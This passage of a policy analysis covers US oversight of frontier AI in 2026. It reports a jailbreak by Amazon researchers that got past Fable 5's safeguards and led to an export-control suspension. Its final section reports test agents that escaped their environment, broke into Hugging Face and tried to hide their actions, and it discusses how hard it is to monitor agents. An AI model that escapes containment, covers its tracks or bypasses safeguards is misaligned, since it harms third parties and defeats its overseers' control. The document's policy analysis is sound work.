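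In his organisational-process model, leaders in a crisis mostly choose among routines that agencies have already practised, and the agencies then carry them out in their usual way. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out their missile sites much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. The model seems to favour CAISI, which by early May had five sets of agreements and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

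But which routine fits depends on how leaders describe the problem. CAISI's routine suits measuring commercial products, while those of the NSA and CISA suit stopping cyberattacks, which is mostly how the White House described the problem after Mythos. The theoretical model also helps explain why Trump gave the work to existing agencies instead of creating Cairncross's proposed centre, which would have started with no routines.

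Allison's governmental-politics model, the best-known version of the bureaucratic politics view, focuses on senior officials. Their jobs shape what they want, and their influence depends on formal authority, expertise, skill and access to the president. Horizon's guide and the order together give a rough picture of the bargaining.

| Body | Expertise in early 2026 | Access to the president | Role in the order |
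|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Large cyber staff and classified networks | Through the defence secretary | Decides which models are covered, and co-leads the benchmark |
| Treasury | Bank security, but little work on AI | Bessent, in person | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws, and co-leads the benchmark |
| National Cyber Director | A few dozen staff | Works in the White House | Reportedly led much of the drafting, and is consulted on most of it |
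| CISA | Defence of civilian networks | Third acting director | Co-leads the benchmark |
| CAISI | Testing frontier models | Through NIST's director and the commerce secretary | None by name |

CAISI's defeat fits the model. CAISI probably knew more about testing frontier models than anyone else involved, but two layers of management separated its director from the president, and Cairncross's office was doing the drafting.

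The Treasury's role is a problem for both models. The Treasury had a routine for warning banks about cyber threats, which may explain why it leads the clearinghouse, where agencies and companies find flaws and coordinate repairs. But it also co-leads the work of measuring what AI models can do, for which it had no routine. Bargaining explains this better, because Bessent took up the issue early and had influence, but only in hindsight. Horizon notes that few observers six months earlier would have predicted the Treasury's role. An analyst using Allison's model would look for the officials with access who care most, and before April nobody had much reason to think the treasury secretary would be one of them.

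CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and had no permanent director, which should have weakened its bargaining position. It still became one of the three bodies leading the work, probably because it is legally responsible for civilian networks. Two of the three, CISA and the Treasury, were civilian, but the NSA had the decisive vote.

Lutnick's behavior also did not fit the model, in which officials defend their own territory. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a Commerce official's claim that in about April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage CAISI jointly with him. If so, he offered a rival shared control before the contest began. He may have hoped that patrons in the White House would give CAISI more influence.

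In 1972, the political scientist Stephen Krasner criticized Allison's approach, arguing that presidents choose the people who bargain and can overrule them. The events of 21 May support his argument. Trump disliked parts of a text that had taken months to negotiate, and he dropped it in a morning.

### What agency design and the need for experts predict

In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Amy Zegart argued that the usual theories of American bureaucracy were based on domestic regulators. Interest groups and their allies in Congress fight over how those agencies are designed. In national security, interest groups have traditionally been weaker, legislators gain less from involvement, and much of the work is secret. The president and the existing agencies therefore settle most of the design, and the agencies protect themselves. In 1947, for example, the military services helped ensure that the new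 CIA would have little power over their own intelligence work.

On this account, CAISI's prospects depended on whether people saw model testing as a service to industry or as a security function. Once they saw it as a security function, CAISI's supporters in companies and Congress should have had less influence. This is roughly what happened on the question of who decides. OpenAI argued for CAISI, and a bill to write the centre into law was going through the House, but the president settled the matter by order and gave the decision to an existing agency.

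Zegart's account fits the strictness of the review less well. The companies were far better organised than any interest group in the security debates of 1947, and they owned the models the government wanted to test. Between May and June the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the final order disclaimed any licensing power. The industry got much of the leniency it wanted, even though the security officials won the dispute over who would review the models.

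She also expects an agency's first design to last, but CAISI's did not, perhaps because no statute protected it. By October the White House was planning to bring three of CAISI's senior officials under its own staff.

Competence–control theory holds that governments depend on experts they cannot fully command, and that the more a government controls these experts, the more it risks losing what made them useful. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) applies the theory to the Pentagon and private technology companies. Fast technological change makes the state more dependent on companies, while rivalry with other powers makes it want more control. The paper predicts a different approach for each combination of these two pressures.

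| Technological change | Geopolitical rivalry | Expected approach |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | The state and companies build capacity together |
| Strong, and the main pressure | Weaker | Soft regulation, with voluntary guidelines and little enforcement |
| Weaker | Strong, and the main pressure | The state builds its own capacity so that it can do without the companies |
| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation, with binding rules, monitoring and penalties |

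Both pressures were strong in spring 2026, so the theory predicts hard regulation. The order of 2 June was soft, except for its request that the NSA and its partners build capacity. The theory fits the military's own purchases better, and these are closer to the theory's original subject. Hegseth's designation was a penalty, and NSPM-11 makes the government's demands binding through contracts.

The theory does not cover which agency should act for the government, but the same trade-off applies to that choice. The NSA offered the president more control over what the tests revealed, while CAISI's usefulness depended on companies voluntarily giving it their models. In June the president tried to have both control and voluntary access. This arrangement lasted ten days, until the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

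## June 2026: the export-control order that shut down two AI models

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Trump's order of 2 June gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in testing frontier models. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. This was a civilian decision in the sense that a civilian department made it, but Lutnick used a law for keeping sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and he published no findings.

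### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including separate AI systems that blocked most hacking-related requests. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another source said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

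Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says the White House learned of this almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Jassy's warning may have been less accidental, as *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. At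 least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic said officials gave it 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both models down and would not describe the threat. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei argued the jailbreak was narrow. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

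The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to "any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied until further notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

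Lutnick signed the letter, but he did not decide alone. Bessent had taken Jassy's complaint and argued with Amodei by phone, and Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Commerce had the legal power they needed, much as the mortgage regulator had the power the Treasury needed in 2008.

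### Eighteen days, and a request to OpenAI

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

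In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. It had also trained a new filter, which by its own figures blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

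OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready in the same fortnight. On 26 June it released a preview only to partners that the government had approved. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) describe this limit as a request from the administration. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials barred the public release, then lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. The difference between a request and a bar was probably small by then, because an official had told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Trump's order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and this contradiction is the main complaint in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

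### When is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules. It normally publishes lists of what needs a licence, but it can instead send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and need not be public. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

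Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a California firm shows a controlled design to a visiting French engineer, the law treats that as an export to France. US permanent residents don't count as foreigners under the rule.

The rule fits some uses of an AI model much better than others. A foreign engineer at Anthropic may handle the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, and anyone who has the weights can run a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers this the clearest fit. A French student in Boston or a programmer in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers.

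Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the student's case is probably not a "release." The Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release by itself, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Rozenshtein observes that the House would hardly have needed to do this if the law already covered them.

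The government has two possible replies. One is that access to a model may amount to release, because people can use it to extract the model's abilities. They can do this through distillation, which means asking the model a vast number of questions and training a rival on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, work back from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

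Rozenshtein suggests the other reply. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build software for cyberattacks might qualify. An answer is clearly released to the user, so the first objection does not apply. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer. To justify a ban on every answer, including help with a school essay, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest.

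The legal provisions cited in the letter were also a poor match for what it did. The first was a regulation on military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick feared such users might obtain the models, but he also banned Canadians and Britons. The second was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which an export-control specialist told Reuters the department had never used. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order looks legally defensible as applied to the model weights but weak as applied to ordinary users, who were nearly all the people it affected.

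### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers went to court. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. In the filing, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, because it could not recover any ground it lost to competitors while Fable 5 was off.

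Legion mainly argued that no statute authorised the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports its claim that no existing export classification covers access to a model on somebody else's servers. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser thinks this argument has the largest consequences, since it would apply to almost any attempt to regulate AI under an older law. Finally, Legion cited the Berman Amendment, which stops presidents from using emergency sanctions powers against "informational materials". Lutnick had not relied on those powers, so Legion seems to have cited the amendment to prevent the government from falling back on them.

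Legion had good reason to challenge the government's authority rather than its judgment. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people challenge a federal agency for acting arbitrarily. A plaintiff can still argue that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to argue that the official's evidence was weak.

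No court appears to have ruled on the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to cancel. Courts sometimes continue with such cases when the government could repeat the action, and Lutnick had kept that option open. Unless a court decides whether such orders are legal or Congress changes the law, the next commerce secretary can send the same kind of letter.

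### Who checked Amazon's claim?

It is not publicly known whether CAISI, the NSA or anyone else in government reproduced Amazon's findings before Lutnick signed the letter. In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and identify who took part in them. They also asked whether he had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that they believe the law requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

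According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say when the first tests took place. If they came before the release, Lutnick's own department already had an expert opinion on the safeguards when he acted. If they came afterwards, CAISI was helping to settle a dispute that others had started. Anthropic had an incentive to quote a favourable verdict, and because CAISI was barred from publishing, outsiders had no CAISI report to compare with it.

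No public evidence shows that the NSA tested Amazon's claim, but Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, among them a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off one such company when asked. Worry about who had access may explain why Lutnick's order also covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, since they already had a version with fewer safeguards.

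Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic. It reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". But Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and Semafor reported that people in government suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using it. Nolan notes that the evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company.

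The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools and by how many different tasks they unlock. Its tests suggest that Amazon's examples would score low on the first measure. They provide less evidence about the second, which is what would worry an official who had just learned of a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic responds that thousands of hours of testing had found no jailbreak that worked broadly.

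### A civilian department using a security law

People who want a civilian regulator in charge usually want decisions made outside the military and intelligence agencies, with published reasons, known standards and some way to appeal. The FDA offered much of this when it reviewed COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. In June 2026 Anthropic faced a civilian decision-maker but had almost none of these procedural protections.

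The order of 2 June and Commerce's letter show that the agency in charge can be a poor guide to how a process works. The order favoured the NSA, a spy agency, but it was public, voluntary and limited to 30 days, while Commerce's letter was secret, binding and open-ended. An AI company might well have preferred the NSA's process in June. CAISI was in the same department as the export-control bureau, but the export law did not require Lutnick to wait for CAISI's findings or publish them.

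The choice of agency still matters. Members of Congress could write to a cabinet secretary about an unclassified letter, and a customer could sue over it. Both would have been harder if the NSA had acted through classified channels. Personal quarrels also complicate the lesson, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and some observers saw it as revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection. If revenge was the motive, better procedure would have helped mainly by forcing officials to give a reason that others could check.

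### Was it reasonable to act first?

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for the government. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later, because the government can restore a model within days but can't undo an attack on a hospital or a bank. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* similarly argues that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to bypass, the risk was large enough that it could prompt government intervention with any other technology. Amodei himself had written that month that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Officials also say they tried persuasion before issuing the order.

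This is a good defence of the decision made on the first evening. Bessent had a warning from a credible company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and he could not know how much worse the problem was than the examples showed. Waiting two weeks for a full evaluation would have left the model available to anyone who had found the same trick.

This argument is weaker as a defence of the order's scope. A ban on foreign users does not stop an American criminal, and the order did so only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones and had to shut out both. The order also took Mythos 5 from people who were using it to repair software, and more than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions within two days. Legion said it could not recover what it lost from the suspension, even though the government could reverse the suspension itself.

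The defence also depends on what happens after the first evening. FISA set a deadline for taking an emergency wiretap to a judge, but Lutnick's letter set none for showing that the danger was real. The talks that followed were private. When Lutnick lifted the order, he cited Anthropic's cooperation and commitments but published no finding on whether Amazon's jailbreak had been dangerous.

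## July to December 2026: AI agents break out of tests, and an intelligence chief takes the lead

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from the closed environment where it was testing them and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. An agent is a model that works through a long task without a person prompting each step. Investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had taken part and had tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. People had set the goal of the test but had not told the agents to attack another company. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents, and by October the known incidents included attempts to hack into federal databases, as CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) noted.

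The attack was a focusing event, but the companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). In the spring, officials had argued over who should test models that were ready for release. But the July attack came from a company's own tests, and no federal law specifically required the company to tell anyone.

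### Who had to be told

California already had a civilian mechanism for reporting AI incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

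It is doubtful whether the July attack counted as a critical safety incident. The act covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over one. A break-in at a software company would not normally meet any of these criteria. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that covered their tracks might qualify, but the act excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and OpenAI could have argued that its test was such an evaluation.

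The act also exempts these reports from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary is not due until 2027 and will not name companies, so outsiders could not look up whether OpenAI or anyone else had filed a report. If OpenAI filed one, the Office of Emergency Services could pass it to other agencies, but the act gave the office no power to stop a test.

The federal bodies were mostly working on other problems. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, which grew out of the 2 June order, to coordinate how agencies and companies find and repair software flaws. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it brought "a wartime footing to the cyber domain". Faster repairs would make it harder for an escaped agent to break into other systems, but they would not prevent its escape from the laboratory.

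The review framework under the same order was also of limited use. On 4 August officials went through a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. Gold found that people inside the companies were still unsure which models it would cover. Even a clear framework would have applied to models about to go to outside users, which is too late for an agent that escapes during earlier tests.

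CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months in the job, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to head NIST. CAISI had never had power over how companies ran their internal tests, so it probably could not have prevented the July attack. With a permanent director and permission to speak, it might have been the obvious body to investigate afterwards.

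The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about CAISI's lack of a permanent director. At least two bipartisan bills on AI safety and regulation were moving through the House and Senate. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now runs a political fund that supports AI safety, told Gold that six months earlier nobody in Congress had treated the subject as an immediate priority. He predicted major legislation within eight months, or by about the end of April 2027.

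### The accord and the Force

President Trump did not accept that the incidents called for regulation. In mid-September he told a technology conference by phone that fears about AI were "all a hoax", though he also said the country had to be careful. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the companies promised internal checks on what their models can do, risk assessments and outside reviews, but the agreement seems to carry no legal force. Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

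On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force first met on 15 October and divided up its work, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes.

| Official | Main post | Task in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the Force, and leads work on carrying out the accord with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross |
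| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Reporting of incidents and the response to them |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science and technology council | A study of AI's risks |

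Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth as a member too, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the first meeting, the report is due in mid-February 2027.

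Two of the four officials in charge come from civilian agencies and two from security agencies, but the main problem exposed by the July attack went to Michael, the Pentagon official. The attack had shown that the government had no reliable way of hearing about such incidents. Michael's committee is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". The committee may decide that the warnings should go to a civilian agency, but if it chooses the Pentagon, Anthropic will be reporting its failures to the department that tried to blacklist it.

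Kupor's assignment is odder. He was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government, and his agency deals with federal employees, not power stations or hospitals. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, already works with the companies that run such infrastructure. In June it had been one of three bodies leading the government's new work on AI and cyberattacks, but it was not included in the Force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' warnings that the Force could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without CISA. Under Allison's organisational-process model, an agency with practised routines should have had an advantage, but CISA's routines did not secure it a place on the Force.

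Ferguson's committee has the clearest route to enforcement. Clayton said the government would pursue any wrongdoing through the FTC or the Justice Department, which have legal powers that the Force lacks. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. It might treat a broken safety pledge the same way, which would give the voluntary accord some legal weight. But it would have to show that the pledge was specific enough to break and that it mattered to consumers, which would be harder to show for a pledge made to the president at a lunch than for a privacy policy.

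The Force has not yet proposed new duties. Under its reported charter, it is to consider whether the law should require companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. But members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to the White House account relayed in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Kupor told CNBC that the government should be able to check companies' safety claims for itself. He suggested that independent auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). To verify an audit of a frontier model, officials need to know how to test such models, and the government's main civilian team with that skill was at CAISI.

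### A financial regulator in an intelligence job

The Force looks like a clear case of an intelligence agency taking over. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reports that Clayton called AI a "national security issue" in September and rejected calls for a pause. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton's new role also puts him in charge of discussions about domestic technology and economic policy, which are well outside an intelligence director's usual work.

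Clayton had been Director of National Intelligence only since August. He had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, in Trump's first term, and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. When he explained how he expected AI oversight to develop, he cited the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve had worked out models of risk with banks and other firms. That is a civilian regulator's idea, but it depends on a power to compel firms that the Force doesn't have. Banks discuss risk models with the Federal Reserve knowing that it can order them to hold more capital.

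Under Allison's governmental-politics model, Clayton's current job would matter more than his last one. An intelligence director reviews foreign threats every morning and runs agencies that work in secret. But Trump seems to have chosen Clayton at least as much for who he is as for the office he holds. Trump had earlier given the title of AI czar to Sacks, an investor who did not run an agency. If Clayton left, Trump could as easily give the lead to the next treasury secretary as to the next intelligence director.

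The intelligence agencies also got less than some officials had wanted in the spring, when Cairncross's office proposed a large, permanent evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. In October the director instead became chair of a temporary committee, which has no announced testing staff or enforcement powers of its own and has to deal with consumer and religious groups as well as AI companies. The committee could still recommend such a centre in February, and the director, who would oversee the centre, would present the recommendation.

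Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees the choice of Clayton and Michael as part of a wider change. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), he argues that the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Copenhagen School would call this securitization, though an unusual case, because the president was telling the public that the danger was a hoax. Trump asked the Force to secure America's lead over other countries. If that lead is the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, a rule that slows American companies can look like part of the threat, even if it is meant to stop their agents from attacking hospitals.

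Toh's criticism applies well to the unpublished review framework and Michael's committee. It applies less well to the Force as a whole, because the White House has published accounts of the Force's work and an FTC chairman is responsible for consumer protection. How much the chairman's role matters will depend on whether Ferguson's committee brings any cases.

### The Justice Department's task force

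The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under a memorandum dated 13 October. Its chairs are two senior officials whom the attorney general designated, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to National Law Review (2026), the memorandum gives it six jobs:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
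- keep investigations by different offices from colliding
- recommend enforcement priorities
- act as the main contact for Clayton's Force
- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate civil lawsuits the department brings over AI
- write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge companies' compliance, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation"

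The memorandum focuses on people who misuse AI, including foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The July attack doesn't fit easily, because nobody set out to misuse the agents. American hacking law generally covers only intentional break-ins, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that OpenAI intended what its agents did.

If the task force asks, prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. According to the law review's account, the memorandum does not appear to require approval, but the extra step will probably slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue. The notice could also let officials who want to help the industry discourage a case early. But a prosecutor in a small office who has never seen an AI case would benefit from working with colleagues who have.

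The department set up the earlier task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The same federal officials will therefore coordinate both enforcement against misuse of AI and lawsuits against states that regulate AI. California's reporting duty could become a target. If the department sued and won, it would remove a civilian reporting channel before the Force had produced a federal one.

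### CAISI by November

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had told it to stop five months earlier, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. CAISI had also lost other staff, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked those who remained to report informally to one of its own offices.

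Reuters, citing The Information, had described a related plan in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. The accounts differ on whether people would move or only report to someone new, and the White House gave the Associated Press no specific answers.

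Critics of the arrangement worry that political appointees could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. Those findings could affect decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope is that such bodies employ nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The worry is reasonable, although there is no public evidence that anybody has changed a finding. Outsiders would have trouble noticing a change because they can't compare private findings with published ones.

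Others argue that closeness to the president could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Distance from the president was certainly part of its problem in the spring. But the benefit might go to three officials rather than to the centre. CAISI was small, so losing its senior people to the White House would weaken it. Moving them also would not increase its $10 million allocation, which Congress would have to raise.

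This is close to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department and got a name that matched Trump's vocabulary, but the people it answered to changed without a statute or a public order. It did not become a security agency, since Kratsios and Cairncross both run civilian offices. But it lost some of its distance from politics, and that distance is one reason people want civilian experts to do this work.

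In August some officials still favoured sending the testing through the NSA, while others told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. There were also suggestions of moving CAISI to another department. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks CAISI is essential for some tests that only a government can run well, such as checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A civilian tester would need cleared staff and secure computers to do this, so keeping CAISI out of classified work would also make it less useful.

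Agents have made testing harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check the final result. If an agent has to book a flight, the tester checks whether it booked the right one and could miss a serious mistake along the way. The July agents were pursuing the goal people had set them, so a test that looked only at the goal might have counted the attack as a success. Somebody has to read the agent's steps, but there may be thousands, and a centre with 30 people can't read many of them.

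Private evaluators might do some of this. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent firms that check their safety practices, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role is left for government testers if companies set up or hire their own. Government testers could check the auditors, as Kupor suggested, but nobody had given CAISI that job.

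### After the midterm elections

The Force met again on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections, and discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The administration had still not announced any reporting requirements.

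The Force's voluntary approach depends partly on a 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from some lawsuits and penalties for monitoring their networks for threats or sharing what they find. In September, Congress had extended the act only until early December. If that protection were about to expire, a company's lawyers would probably advise against telling the government about a break-in, even if the Force encouraged it.

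Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027, about a month before the Force's report is due. Democratic representative Lori Trahan had already criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer had questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The new majority can call Clayton and Lutnick to testify and can demand CAISI's unpublished findings. It can also try to add CAISI funding to spending bills that Trump needs. But Trump has refused to accept more regulation of AI, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law that gives CAISI its own powers will need either his signature or many Republican votes.

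## Britain's AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

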